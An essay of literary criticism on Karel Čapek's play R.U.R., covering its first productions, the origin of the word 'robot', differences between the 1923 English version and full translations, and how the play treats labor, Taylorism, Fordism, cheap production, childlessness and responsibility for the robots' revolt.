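# Labor, capitalism and dehumanization in Karel Čapek's R.U.R.

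## The play, its author and its versions

*R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, is about a company called Rossum's Universal Robots that manufactures artificial workers and sells them around the world. Čapek published the play in November 1920, and it premiered in January 1921. Most of the world's languages took the word "robot" from it. The robots in the play are living bodies of synthetic flesh rather than metal machines, and the company assembles them in a factory and sells them by the piece. By the end they have killed all but one human. This catastrophe results from the company's success in selling cheap labor. Critics have connected the play with Henry Ford's assembly line, capitalism, the revolutions of those years, and dehumanization, the treatment of people as mere instruments of production.

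### Čapek and the first productions

Čapek (1890–1938) was thirty when the book came out. His father had been a doctor at a textile factory in Bohemia. Čapek took a doctorate in philosophy in Prague in 1915, and a disease of the spine kept him out of the army during the First World War. In 1920 he was an editor at a Prague newspaper alongside his brother Josef, a painter and writer with whom he often worked. Holý (2018), in *Karel Čapek*, a study guide from the Czech Academy of Sciences, traces *R.U.R.* to two shocks. Doctors had found in Čapek an illness they believed was fatal, and the war had turned admired inventions into gas, aircraft and tanks. Čapek and his circle came out of the war distrusting both unlimited technical power and grand schemes for human happiness. He was a democrat who supported Tomáš Masaryk, the first president of Czechoslovakia, founded in 1918, and he shared Masaryk's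 preference for small daily improvements. In the play, the builder Alquist thinks it better to lay a single brick than to draw up plans that are too large.

Čapek finished the play in the spring of 1920. The National Theatre in Prague was supposed to give the premiere, but amateurs in Hradec Králové, a town where Čapek had gone to school, performed it first, on 2 January 1921. The National Theatre followed on 25 January, with costumes by Josef, and repeated the play sixty-three times. Holý quotes a newspaper of the day that described queues at the box office from six in the morning and a black market in tickets. Productions in Aachen, Warsaw and Belgrade came next. The Theatre Guild opened the play at the Garrick Theatre in New York on 9 October 1922, according to Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022), a reprint of the Guild's own preface, and gave 184 performances. The play was staged in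 London in 1923.

### What happens in the play

Six men run the factory. Harry Domin is the general manager, and Fabry is in charge of engineering, Dr. Gall of physiology, Hallemeier of training the robots, Busman of commerce, and Alquist of construction. Several characters have meaningful names. Holý derives Rossum from the Czech *rozum* ("reason"), Domin from the Latin *dominus* ("lord"), Busman from the English "business" and, less certainly, Alquist from the Latin *aliquis* ("anyone").

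The play opens in Domin's office on a remote island. In David Wyllie's English translation of the full text, Čapek's *R.U.R.* (2010), Domin is dictating a letter confirming an order from Hamburg for fifteen thousand robots when Helena Glory, aged twenty-one, comes in with her influential father's visiting card. Domin tells her how the firm began. Old Rossum, a scientist, settled on the island in 1920 and in 1932 discovered a substance that behaved like living matter. He then spent ten years making one man, who lived for three days. His nephew, an engineer, thought this ridiculous, shut the old man up in a laboratory and turned the discovery into an industry.

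Helena mistakes Domin's robot typist, Sulla, for a human girl. To convince her otherwise, Domin orders another robot, Marius, to take Sulla away to be cut open, and neither robot objects. Helena then makes the opposite mistake and takes the managers for robots. She has come on behalf of a humanitarian league that wants to free the robots, an idea the managers find absurd. Hallemeier admits that robots occasionally throw down their work and gnash their teeth, which he attributes to a defect, though Helena suspects they have souls. Within an hour or two of meeting her, Domin asks Helena to marry him, and she accepts.

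Ten years pass. Robots do the world's work, and governments have armed them and sent them to war. People no longer need to work, and they have stopped having children. The managers know that the robots abroad have risen, but they keep the news from Helena. At her request, Gall has secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more like human beings, and some of these become leaders of the revolt. Hoping to end the manufacture of robots, Helena burns old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make the living substance. Meanwhile, the robots issue a manifesto in which they order the extermination of mankind and insist that "Work must not cease!"

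In the siege that follows, robots gather along the garden fence and stand in silence. Fabry runs a current through the fence, and a small bulb on the mantelpiece shows the managers that the men in the power station are still holding out. The managers plan to trade the manuscript for their lives, until Helena confesses that she has burned it. Busman tries to buy the robots off and dies in the attempt. The bulb goes out, and the robots break in and kill everyone except Alquist. Radius, one of their leaders, spares him because he works with his hands as they do.

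In the last part, Alquist sits in a laboratory trying to recover the lost process. The robots have looked for other human beings and found none. They wear out after twenty years at most, and they cannot replace themselves because the machines now produce only lumps of bloody flesh. Damon, the robots' ruler, insists that Alquist experiment on a living robot and offers his own body. When Alquist cuts into him, Damon screams offstage, then staggers in wrapped in a stained sheet and says that it is better to live.

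Two other robots remain, Primus and a female robot named Helena, whom Gall had modeled on Domin's wife. They laugh and notice the sunrise. Alquist tests them by proposing to dissect one, and each begs to go in the other's place. Holý contrasts this with the opening scene, in which Marius would have led Sulla off to be dissected without a thought. Alquist names the pair Adam and Eve and sends them into the world. Then he recites the creation of man from the Bible and declares that life will not perish.

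According to Holý, the play first ended with Busman offering the robots a business deal, the manuscript in exchange for the freedom of the last people on the island, and Čapek added that hopeful ending with the lovers later.

### The word "robot"

Čapek described the origin of the word *robot* in a newspaper column of 24 December 1933, which Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) prints in English. Just after the idea for the play came to him, he hurried to Josef, who was at his easel with a brush in his mouth, and said he did not know what to call his artificial workers. He had thought of *laboři*, from the Latin for work, but found it too literal ("bookish" in another translation). Josef muttered that he should call them *roboti*.

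According to the usual account, which the Linda Hall Library repeats on its website, Josef made the word from *robota*, Czech for drudgery. Jonathan Bolton, who teaches Slavic literature at Harvard, points out in *Prove You're Not a Robot* (2024) that nothing in the anecdote supports this derivation. He thinks Josef was more likely steering his brother from a Latin root to a Slavic one. Words for work in the Slavic languages share the roots *rab-* and *rob-*, and Old Church Slavonic had a related word for a servant or slave. On this view, it is impossible to establish what Josef had in mind.

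"Robot" is closely related to *robota*. A Czech-German dictionary of the 1830s, which Bolton consulted, defines *robota* as work in general, especially hard or unpleasant work; work that people do badly because they are forced to do it; servitude; and the fixed number of days that serfs owed their lords. The Austrian Empire abolished that last obligation after the revolutions of 1848. By the twentieth century the word could also mean office drudgery, which suits a play whose first robot is a typist. Unlike serfs, however, the robots have no days on which they can work for themselves. When the factory whistle blows for lunch, Domin remarks that they do not know when to stop.

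Bolton's doubt about Josef's reasons does not apply to Karel's associations. In May 1920 Karel reviewed *Chrám práce* (*The Cathedral of Work*), Jindřich Fleischner's book in praise of creative labor. He wrote of rulers who compel others to work through "subjugation, slavery, robota", and described machines as slaves of iron that had made human slaves unnecessary. If Holý's dating is right, Karel had finished the play only weeks before, so he was connecting serf labor with machine labor around the time he wrote it. That is reason enough to consider *robota* when reading the play, though an uncertain etymology cannot settle what the robots stand for.

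The word "robot" first appears as a brand name, in the play's English subtitle, *Rossum's Universal Robots*. Bolton infers that to a Czech reader in 1920 it would have sounded like a foreign import, another overtone that English readers miss. Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the edition Samuel French published in New York, nevertheless described "robot" as simply the Czech word for "worker".

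### The English versions

Most English speakers know the play from a shortened and altered text of 1923, which Paul Selver translated and Nigel Playfair adapted for the stage. Čejková (2023), in *The upcoming book "R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life"*, thinks Selver's is probably still the most used English translation. Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) compares three differing versions of it, all with a 1923 copyright. The two American versions, from Doubleday and Samuel French, end soon after Alquist calls the robots Adam and Eve. The British version, from Oxford University Press, keeps his closing speech, at least in the 1966 reprint that the journal's editors could find.

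Even the numbering of the acts differs, so that "Act One" means one thing to a reader of the full text and another to a reader of the American printings:

| What happens | Full text | 1923 American printings |
|---|---|---|
| Helena visits the factory | Prologue | Act One |
| Ten years later, Helena burns the manuscript | Act One | Act Two |
| The siege and the killing of the managers | Act Two | Act Three |
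| Alquist in the laboratory, Primus and the robot Helena | Act Three | Epilogue |

Merritt Abrash compared Selver's text with a complete translation in a 1991 essay, which a course blog, *RUR* (2013), reproduces at length. Seventeen of the complete translation's seventy-four pages had no counterpart in Selver, and more than half of the laboratory scenes were missing. Selver's text omits Damon and puts Radius in his place. Alquist enters the dissecting room but comes straight out, unable to begin, so the audience never sees a robot bleed or hears one discover that it wants to live.

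Smaller changes have the same effect. Selver's text replaces "organism" with "mechanism" and "bloody chunks of meat" with "shapeless clods". It also avoids the words "sterile" and "infertile". Abrash treats this mainly as prudery, but the omission matters more than that because the human race stops having children in the play. According to the cast notes in the Samuel French edition, most of the robots should move with "absolute mechanical precision". Čapek's own stage direction uses an adjective that Bolton would translate as "brusque" or "abrupt", which might also describe an overworked clerk. Together, the changes make the robots less like manufactured flesh and more like machinery, so it is harder to see them as workers.

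Translation has also obscured how the two Rossums are related. In the Czech text, the Project Gutenberg edition of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (2004), Domin introduces the younger one as *synovec starého*, the old man's nephew. At the same point the Samuel French text has only "young Rossum, an engineer", and readers have naturally taken the two for father and son. Even *RUR* (Jerz, 1999), an online introduction that quotes from the newer translation, calls the founders "father-and-son".

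Scholars dispute who made the cuts. Abrash blamed Selver, but Robert Philmus replied in 2001 that the English text was a "translation by committee". Draga Šaričová supports Philmus in *The plays R.U.R. and And So Ad Infinitum* (2023), a thesis that draws on the archives of Oxford University Press and the British Library. She argues that Selver changed less than his critics suppose, given the Czech material he worked from, and that British censors demanded some of the changes and Playfair contributed to others. In June 1923 Čapek sent the play's last lines to Edward Marsh, an English patron of the arts, with a note that the English version had suppressed them.

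Complete translations have existed since Claudia Novack-Jones published hers in 1990. Wyllie's is free online, and Štěpán Šimek's appeared in 2024 in a volume with twenty essays, most of them by scientists. But Bolton, who reviewed that volume, found that some of its contributors still relied on the 1923 version and that only one of the twenty mentioned Damon.

The differences between the versions bear on each of the three questions the play raises about work. The first, prompted by the factory visit, is what the robot is for and how much of a human being young Rossum had to discard to make it. The second, raised ten years later, is what happens to people once labor costs almost nothing. The third, raised when the robots come through the garden fence, is whose revolt it is.

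## The cheapest worker: how the robot was designed

In the full text, old Rossum insists on copying every gland and organ of the human body, and Domin lists the appendix, the tonsils, the navel and, with some embarrassment, the sexual organs. Čapek's 1923 English version keeps only the general statement, without the list. Old Rossum wanted to prove that nobody needed God to make a man, not to produce workers, and leaving parts out would have weakened the proof. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes an interview in which Čapek explained the two founders to the London *Saturday Review*. Old Rossum stood for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century, and his nephew was the modern scientist, "not concerned to prove, but to manufacture".

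### From a whole man to a robot

Young Rossum first objects that his uncle's method is too slow, saying that anyone who cannot work faster than nature might as well give up. He then studies anatomy and finds the body too complicated. A man feels joy, plays the violin (in the Czech *RUR*; the piano in the 1923 version) and likes going for walks, none of which helps him weave cloth or add up figures. Young Rossum sees making a worker as the same kind of job as making an engine, which nobody would decorate with tassels.

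Domin then asks Helena what sort of worker is best, and she suggests an honest and dedicated one. He replies that the best worker is the cheapest, and the cheapest is the one with the fewest needs. This argument is separate from his point about engines, though he does not distinguish them. A simple body saves the factory money because it is quicker to make, while a worker with few needs saves the buyer money every day because it costs little to keep. Joy and music are waste under both arguments. Domin himself concludes, with some pride, that young Rossum threw out the man by throwing out everything that did not directly serve work.

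Alena Dvořáková, in the Dublin Review of Books' *A Great Worker* (2021), calls this "ruthless cost-benefit analysis", but she also points out that the robots still look male or female, even though they have lost the organs and desires they would need to reproduce. When Helena asks why, Domin answers that there is a demand for it, since people are used to housemaids, shop assistants and typists being women. So the robot is not quite the bare minimum, because its design keeps the appearance customers expect while removing what only the robot would have enjoyed. Sulla even has the facial down of a blonde.

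The managers also judge human beings by the same test. Fabry tells Helena that one robot replaces two and a half workmen, and that from a technical point of view the whole of childhood is "simply a waste of time". He is right if people exist to work, since a child produces nothing for years, but none of the managers ever argues for that premise.

The factory has not abolished childhood altogether either, since robots designed to skip growing up still need some time to do it. In a passage that is in the full text but not the 1923 version, Domin describes what happens to robots after they are assembled. They go into a storeroom to get used to existing, and something inside them still has to grow. Domin says the firm must leave "a little space for natural development". The robots then learn to speak, write and do arithmetic. Domin's Czech verb for this stage, *apretovat*, is a textile term for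 finishing cloth, but Wyllie's translation turns it into an apprenticeship.

### Pain and cramp

Young Rossum also simplified the robots' nervous system too much. They feel almost no pain, so they push their hands into machines, lose fingers and smash their heads. Gall is working on nerves that will let them suffer. He says openly that he is adding pain "for industrial reasons", because it automatically protects against damage. When Helena asks whether this will make the robots happier, he says it will do the opposite, but that they will be technically better.

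Pain is the only human capacity that the firm openly plans to give back. It bases this decision on the worker's cost, just as it did when it removed joy. The worker's experience matters only because pain would keep its hands out of the machinery. Helena then asks why Gall does not create a soul for the robots. Gall says that he cannot, which is the only answer she gets that would stop a firm that wanted to do it. Fabry says that it would not be in the company's interest, and Busman says that it would raise production costs.

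Some robots stop work anyway and gnash their teeth, in fits that Hallemeier calls "Robot's Cramp". He attributes the fits to a defect, and the factory sends these robots to the stamping mill to be crushed. But in the 1923 version he mentions the fits when Helena asks whether the robots ever show defiance, and he does not quite say no. The symptoms would look the same in a broken machine and in a worker who had had enough. The managers treat every case as a broken machine, so they never find out which it is.

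The historian Anna Parker suggests in *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, that Čapek's painful spinal disease may have inspired the robots' cramp. That is possible, but it would not explain why the managers in the play discuss the cramp as a production fault.

The 1923 version does not always emphasize the machinery over the workers. When Helena asks in this scene why the firm does not make the robots happier, Hallemeier answers in the 1923 text, "They are only workmen." In Wyllie's translation, he replies that they are only robots.

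### Taylor, Ford and the assembly room

When Čapek wrote the play, two Americans were already known for asking how much of a worker a job requires. One of them, the engineer Frederick Taylor, developed what he called scientific management. Before this, a foreman set the job and the workman decided how to do it. Taylor wanted managers to watch the job, break it into motions, time each one, drop the useless ones and tell the workman exactly what to do and when to rest.

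Taylor's best-known example, in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), is of laborers loading pig iron onto railroad cars at the Bethlehem Steel works in Pennsylvania. Each man moved about 12.5 tons a day. Taylor calculated that a suitable man could move nearly four times as much if he rested at the right moments. He chose a laborer he called Schmidt, offered to raise his pay from $1.15 a day to $1.85, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift and when to sit down. Schmidt's daily load rose to 47.5 tons, an increase of 280 percent, while his pay rose by about 60 percent. Historians have since found that Taylor embellished the story, but people knew his method through this version.

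Henry Ford's contribution was to bring the work to the man. Fordism means making one standard product in huge numbers on a moving line and selling it cheaply to a mass market. In *My Life and Work* (1922), Ford recounts how workers at his plant in Highland Park, Michigan, cut the time needed to assemble a car chassis. With the chassis standing still, the best time was twelve hours and twenty-eight minutes. When his engineers dragged it by rope past piles of parts, the time fell to five hours and fifty minutes. By 1914 they had raised the line to waist height and divided the work further, so that one man put in a bolt and another added the nut. Assembly then took an hour and thirty-three minutes, an eighth of the original time.

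In the full text, Domin's factory tour includes an assembly line. After the vats for livers and brains and the mill that spins nerves, he describes the *montovna*, or assembly room, where the parts are put together "just like making a car". Each worker adds a single part, and the product moves on automatically to the next worker, *donekonečna* ("without end"). Domin thinks it is the most interesting sight in the factory. He has just told Helena that all the workers on the island are robots, so the robots on this line are building other robots.

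The 1923 version leaves out the assembly room. Helena asks to change the subject at the spinning mill, and the tour ends there. Stepney (2019), in *R.U.R. and the test of time*, noticed while working with both translations that one left the assembly to the imagination and the other described a line like the one Ford had introduced only a few years earlier. The 1923 version also drops Domin's remark that the age of production had followed the age of research. It keeps the reasoning about the cheapest worker, but its factory is an odd mixture of bakery and textile mill that looks a generation older than the one in the other translation.

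The play names neither Taylor nor Ford, and its nearest reference to either is the word "car". Jordan thinks it criticizes the efficiency movement "implicitly", which is a fair description. The brothers' earlier work also suggests that Čapek did not need Taylor or Ford to give him the idea. *Utopie*, a Czech Academy study of utopian writing, describes "The System", a story that Karel and Josef published together in 1908. Its factory owner, John Andrew Ripraton, has built a system on the ideal of the worker as a machine and carried it through without mercy. Then something human wakes in his workers, and they rebel and murder his family. Dvořáková adds that Ripraton strips his men of souls and appetites, including the desire for women, and gives them a mock-scientific species name, *Operarius Utilis Ripratoni*, "Ripraton's useful worker". She dates the story to 1918, probably from a later printing.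 If 1908 is right, the story came three years before Taylor's book and five years before Ford's moving line.

"The System" is also evidence about what a robot is. Ripraton starts with ordinary men and takes things away from them. In the play, young Rossum produces the same kind of worker by leaving those things out from the start, so nobody has to lose them. As late as 1924, according to The Orwell Society, Čapek told the London *Evening Standard* that robots were "humans capable of work but not thinking".

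Taylor changed the task but not the worker, which is a serious objection to reading the play through him. Schmidt loaded iron and was building himself a house after work. His needs made him useful to Taylor, who chose him partly because he was known to be careful with money and got him to follow orders by promising him seventy cents more a day. Ford also depended on his workers' wants. In 1914 he raised pay to five dollars a day, partly because so many men were leaving the line, and he later argued that well-paid workers made good customers. Nobody could manage a robot this way. Hallemeier laughs at the idea of paying robots wages, because there is nothing they would buy and they do not care whether they eat pineapples or straw.

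Yet Taylor did, in effect, choose workers for what they lacked. He wrote that a man suited to handling pig iron for a living should be so stupid and phlegmatic that he resembled an ox. Ford went further, at least on paper. His staff examined 7,882 kinds of job in his factories and worked out that men without legs could do 670 of them and men with one arm another 715. Ford meant this kindly, as proof that industry could employ disabled people, but his staff were still asking young Rossum's question of how much of a man a job uses, and asking it about real people.

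As engineering, the robot takes the same logic further. Taylor and Ford had found that a job might need only part of a person, but they had to hire the whole person. Someone who could build workers to order would have no reason to pay for the rest. The economics are different in kind, because young Rossum treats a worker's needs only as a cost. For Taylor and Ford, those needs were also why the worker came to work, and for Ford they were part of the market.

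### The managers

Holý reads the robots' connection with industry in two ways. They may represent assembly line workers, whose repeated movements turn them into tools, or they may caricature the mechanized mass man whom industrial society produces. The second reading includes far more people, among them those who run the factory.

Čapek makes this point as farce when Helena mistakes the managers for robots. Stepney finds this very implausible so soon after her mistake about Sulla, but Domin has just told her that all the officials are robots, and the conversation that follows reinforces her belief. She asks the men whether they mind how people treat them and whether they could have a better life. They are bewildered, though Fabry admits that she may have a point. When she offers the help of her league's two hundred thousand members, Gall wonders whether she means a theater and Hallemeier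 hopes for an orchestra. The managers lack music themselves, although they built their industry on the idea that a worker does not need to play the violin.

Domin says that he and his colleagues talk about production all day, every day, as if they were under a curse. He recites the story of old Rossum's discovery by heart, and in the Czech he rattles it off without commas and pronounces the full stop aloud, as though dictating a letter. He admits that he does not understand the science. A few minutes later he explains that a robot could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word but never thinks of anything new. The shelves in his office hold bottles instead of books. He and his friends named the robots Marius and Sulla because they thought the originals were a pair of lovers, and Helena tells them that they were Roman generals who fought each other.

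Domin even times his marriage proposal like factory work. He puts his watch on the table and gives Helena five minutes. He counts down the minutes and warns her that if she refuses him she will have to marry one of the other five, suggesting Fabry or Gall. When the others return in their aprons to report that everything is ready in the kitchen, Domin replies that he has finished too.

Jordan argues from scenes like these, and from the later acts, that humans and robots converge. As the robots become more capable and aware, people become more like their machines, until the two are "essentially one and the same". Holý reports that the playwright George Bernard Shaw made a similar claim after a London performance in 1923, when he told the audience that they were all robots. Čapek thought the critics in that debate had paid too much attention to one of his devices, and answered that as the author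 he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

The first scene supports a narrower claim than Jordan's. The managers talk like their robots but don't live like them. They cook their own lunch because robots have no sense of taste and spoil the food. Hallemeier is good with meat, Gall makes a sauce and Busman makes omelettes. They bring flowers to the table, drink, and fall in love at first sight. Even Fabry, who calls the human body a poor machine, goes to find some fruit. Nothing in the scene suggests that any of them has considered simplifying himself.

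## Domin's promise: cheap goods, no work and no children

Busman objects to giving the robots souls because it would raise the cost of production, and he then tells Helena how low that cost has fallen. In the 1923 English version, a robot costs $150, fully dressed, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. Running it costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. In the Czech text, Busman gives the current price as $120, though a poster on Domin's wall offers robots for the tropics at 150. The old price and the hourly cost are the same in both versions.

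### Three-quarters of a cent an hour

Ford paid five dollars for an eight-hour day, or 62.5 cents an hour. Fabry counts one robot as two and a half workmen, who at that wage would cost about $1.56 an hour, some 200 times as much as the robot. A factory using the robot would save $12.44 a day and recover its $150 price in about twelve working days. At the old price of $10,000, recovering the price would have taken more than two and a half years.

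Ford paid unusually well, and Busman's prices belong to an imagined future in which everything already costs a third of what it did, but the robot is still much cheaper after allowing for both. If wages had also fallen by two-thirds, the men would still cost about seventy times as much as the robot. At $1.15 a day, the old pay of Taylor's pig-iron handlers, the robot would pay for itself in about nine weeks. Busman does not make clear whether his hourly figure includes the purchase price, but spreading $150 over twenty years of eight-hour days adds only about a third of a cent an hour.

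The men could not keep their jobs by accepting lower wages either. To match the robot, each would have to work for 0.3 cents an hour, or 2.4 cents for an eight-hour day. Busman says bread now costs two cents a pound in Europe, so one pound would take most of a day's pay and leave almost nothing for rent, clothes or a family.

This is why Busman says that factories will "go pop like chestnuts" unless they buy robots at once. A single mill owner who buys them can undercut every mill that hasn't. His rivals then have to buy robots too or close, even if they have nothing against their workers and don't want robots.

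The company also competes with the manufacturers and farmers who buy its robots. It has its own weaving mills and exports cloth at a fifth of other factories' prices, and it has put half a million robots on the Argentine pampas to grow grain. In the Czech text, Busman boasts that Europe's two-cent bread is "our" bread. The company has plenty of robots for both industries, since in the full text the factory makes fifteen thousand a day, enough by Fabry's ratio to replace 37,500 workmen.

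Helena asks whether the factories will get rid of their workers. Busman says that of course they will, and asks what she pays for bread, which she doesn't know.

### Paradise in ten years

Alquist says that all the workers in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees, but he regards unemployment as the first stage of something better. People need wages because goods cost money. Busman expects prices to fall to a tenth of their current level within five years, and Domin says that within ten, robots will produce so much grain and cloth that things will have practically no price. On this argument, a worker who then loses his wages will lose nothing he needs, and he will be free of the job. Domin expects this to end both poverty and people's servitude to one another.

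In the Czech text, Domin adds that everyone may now take as much as he needs. This is close to the communist formula "to each according to his needs", although Domin is the general manager of a company with shareholders.

Domin also wants to abolish the work that people hate. In the full text he addresses the worker as "you" and tells him that he is no longer a laborer or a clerk, that he no longer digs coal or stands at someone else's machine, and that he will not spend his soul on work he cursed. In the 1923 version Domin says only, in general terms, that man will no longer be "a machine and a device for production". This version adds an image, absent from the Czech, of robots washing the feet of the beggar, although there should be no beggars in a world without poverty.

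Čapek had made part of this case himself when he wrote of iron slaves in his review of Fleischner's book. Domin's speech extends that hope to a world where nobody has to work, and Čapek gave him some of the best lines in the scene.

Domin's argument has two gaps. He does not explain how people without wages will buy even two-cent bread during the ten years before it becomes free. In Wyllie's translation, he warns Helena that "terrible things" may happen first and that nobody can avoid them, a warning missing from the 1923 version. He also assumes that low costs will lead to low prices. Competition can have that effect, but only Rossum's company knows how to make robots, and Domin gives no reason why its shareholders would let it stop charging for them or for what they produce.

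The next act takes place exactly ten years later, on Domin's deadline. Busman spends the siege doing the accounts and finds that the firm has 520 million in banknotes and checks, so its customers are evidently still paying.

### Alquist and the brick

Alquist's first reply is tentative. He tells Domin that his promise sounds too much like Paradise, and that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". In the Czech he says he does not know what kind. Domin grants that there may have been such virtue, but says that people remaking the world cannot consider what will be lost.

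Ten years later Alquist has found a better answer in laying bricks. In the full text he tells Helena that when he feels anxious he takes off his chief of construction's coat and climbs the scaffolding, and that he has been anxious for years. He describes how good it feels to weigh a brick in the hand, set it down and tap it into place. When he prays, he thanks God for making him tired and asks that people return to work and worry.

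Alquist's defense of work is attractive, but he chose his work. He can put the chief's coat back on whenever he likes, as he does that same morning for Helena's party. A man working at someone else's machine had no higher position to return to. Alquist is praising a craft, while Domin is attacking labor that people do to avoid going hungry, so both can be right.

Domin's plan has room for bricklaying, since in the Czech he says that man will do only what he loves. The 1923 version lacks that sentence and keeps only the promise that everybody will live to perfect himself, which makes Domin and Alquist seem further apart than they are. Their real disagreement is over how people would use their freedom. Domin thinks they would improve themselves. By the second act of the 1923 version, Alquist is praying for God to destroy Domin's work, and in the full text he explains why.

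### What happened to the workers

Helena briefly recounts those ten years. In the 1923 version, workers in America revolted against the robots and smashed them, and people gave the robots firearms to use against the rebels. In the Czech, Helena names no country for the revolt, but she adds that the robots killed a great many people. Governments then turned the robots into soldiers, and there were many wars.

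Robots had already replaced the workmen, so the workmen could gain nothing by striking. They could still try to destroy the robots, but the robots could shoot back. Employers had used robots to save on wages, and governments now used them to put down the people who had lost those wages.

Nana, Helena's old nurse, reads a newspaper aloud, syllable by syllable. It reports that robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians in occupied territory. Helena realizes that they probably did it on their commander's orders, and in the Czech text she tells Nana that people ordered it. In the 1923 version, robot infantry also fire on a crowd in Madrid, killing and wounding nine thousand people.

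Domin says that the managers foresaw all this, and that these are passing troubles on the way to new conditions. In the full text this is at least consistent, since he had warned Helena on the day they met. In the 1923 version he had told her only about the paradise, so the same remark sounds like an excuse made up afterward.

### Why no children are born

Nana then finds the population statistics, with once again no reported births for the past week. Four characters give conflicting explanations.

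Nana thinks God has made women barren to punish people for presuming to create as he does. In the full text she also tells Helena, who has been married for ten years, that God knows very well why he gave her no child. Helena, left in front of the mirror, asks her reflection whether it could help being childless. The 1923 version drops that exchange, and with it the sign that the infertility affects Helena too.

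Helena asks Gall, who as a physiologist ought to know, why children are no longer being born, and he says, "We don't know." When pressed, he says that with so many robots people are becoming superfluous, and that it is almost as if nature had taken offense. In the Czech he also gives an economic reason, a surplus of labor power. A surplus of labor can put people out of work, but Gall never explains how it could make them infertile.

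Helena takes the connection between robot labor and childlessness literally. She burns Rossum's manuscript because, as she later tells the managers, children stopped being born when the world no longer needed human beings to do its work. If robots are the cause, ending their manufacture should bring the children back. Hers is the only explanation anyone acts on, and the robots kill nearly everyone before it can be tested.

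Alquist gives the longest explanation, which appears only in the full text. In Wyllie's translation, when Helena asks him why women have stopped having children, he answers, "Because there's no need for them. Because we've entered into paradise." He calls the whole world "Harry Domin's Sodom", where people no longer reach for their food because robots put it in their mouths. In the Czech, he says that people no longer grow old from work, children or poverty, which places children among the burdens that Domin's paradise has lifted. He then says that women will not bear children to men who are superfluous, which makes the childlessness sound like a refusal rather than an illness.

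In the 1923 version, the same conversation goes from Alquist's prayer to his prediction that mankind will be destroyed, and then he leaves. Helena puts her question only to Gall. The missing speech contains Alquist's definite charge against Domin, that people freed from work have not perfected themselves at all, and without it he is just an old man who dislikes progress. The charge is harsh and perhaps unfair, since he has spent those ten years on an island with five other managers and many robots, and the audience never sees the orgy he describes.

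Victor Olander, an American trade unionist, attributed the childlessness to cost. Industry had always needed a next generation, so wages had to support children as well as workers, but employers who can buy robots stop paying for the raising of workers. The managers talk in similar terms. Fabry calls childhood a waste of time, and the factory can supply a full-grown worker for $150. Olander's reading gives a practical sense to Gall's word "superfluous", and it would explain why poor families could no longer afford children. It does not explain why rich families have none. Helena, for example, is childless even though her husband runs the company and Busman gives her pearls.

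The play gives no biological cause for the end of human births. Nobody mentions a disease or a poison, and Gall reports no medical examinations. Economic pressure or idleness might lower the birth rate, but neither would bring it to zero everywhere at once. Čapek seems to have wanted the connection between the end of work and the end of births to work as it does in a fable. The full text supports this reading with Hallemeier's flowers, which are beautiful and sterile after he has forced them to grow quickly. Helena pulls the petals off one while she decides whether to burn the manuscript.

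In the Samuel French printing of Selver's text, a robot tells Alquist, "You made us sterile", and Gall speaks of mankind dying out "through lack of fertility", so Merritt Abrash's observation that the text avoids the word "sterile" needs a small correction. That printing does lack the long comparison between people and barren flowers.

### Who is responsible

During the siege, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall first blames Europe for teaching the robots to fight. Alquist says the crime was making them at all. Domin, on what he calls the last day of civilization, still does not regret making them, because work was too hard and he wanted to end it.

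Alquist answers that no one else shared Domin's dream. He says old Rossum cared about his godless tricks, young Rossum cared about his fortune, and the shareholders dream of dividends. Domin replies furiously that he would not have worked an hour for their dividends, and that he wanted to make all mankind an aristocracy. The 1923 version adds that "millions of mechanical slaves" would nourish this aristocracy, words that are not in the Czech.

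Domin is probably sincere, but his sincerity changes very little. The shareholders needed him to make and sell robots, whether or not he cared about dividends, and he would have done that for the sake of his ideal alone. His indifference to money also does not show that he was harmless.

Alquist then also accuses science, technology, Domin, himself and everyone else in the room. In the Czech, he says they have killed mankind for their own megalomania, for "someone's profits" and for progress. The 1923 version also mentions profit. Wyllie translates the phrase as "giving some benefit", so a reader who knows only his translation would miss one of Alquist's plainest charges against the business, though it keeps the earlier attack on dividends.

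Gall and Helena each try to take the blame for the altered robots, but Busman calculates that only about one robot in a million was altered and thinks the changes made no practical difference. He blames the number of robots, which the managers did not decide. "It's the demand that controls the output", he says in the 1923 version.

Busman says little more about it there, but in the full text he has a long speech that makes the best economic argument in the play. He says that everyone in the world wanted robots, and that the managers rode an avalanche of demand while chattering about technology, the social question and progress, as if their talk could steer it. In Wyllie's translation, "Every miserable, greedy, dirty new order added its own pebble to the avalanche." Busman had his own dream of a new world economy, but while adding up the accounts he concluded that the small needs of ordinary,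 slightly selfish people, not great dreams, make history.

He made the same argument to Helena ten years earlier, when he was pleased that no factory could refuse to buy robots. He now sees that the company could not easily refuse to sell them either.

Busman, as commercial director, has an interest in describing demand as a force of nature. Demand made it profitable to sell more robots, but the directors still chose to make them, and the company encouraged the demand. Posters in Domin's office advertise robots to everyone and urge manufacturers to order them if they want cheaper products. On the morning of the siege, while he still believes the revolt has failed, Domin announces that he will build a robot factory in every country, though no customer has asked him to.

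The two versions differ on whether anyone could have limited robot production. In the 1923 version, Gall says that all the universities are petitioning for restrictions because mankind will otherwise die out. The shareholders "won't hear of it", governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". The Czech version has neither the petitions nor the shareholders' refusal. When Helena begins to ask why Domin does not limit production, Gall says that Domin has ideas, and that people with ideas should have no influence over the affairs of this world.

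So investors block the limits in one version, and an idealist blocks them in the other. The 1923 version makes the robots less like workers, but in this scene it is harder on their owners. In both versions, Gall also says that people would stone anyone who tried to stop production altogether, because having robots do the work is convenient. This partly supports Busman, since the customers are responsible too, but a buyer who wants one robot has much less power over the total than a company that makes all of them.

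Čapek sided with no single character. In the 1923 *Saturday Review* statement that explained the two Rossums, he called the play a comedy of truth. In his view, Domin is right that technical progress frees people from hard manual labor, and Alquist is right that it demoralizes them. Busman is right that only industry can supply modern needs, Helena is right to fear the machinery, and even the robots are right to revolt. Čapek thought real social conflicts were often like this, with one honest ideal against another rather than truth against selfish error.

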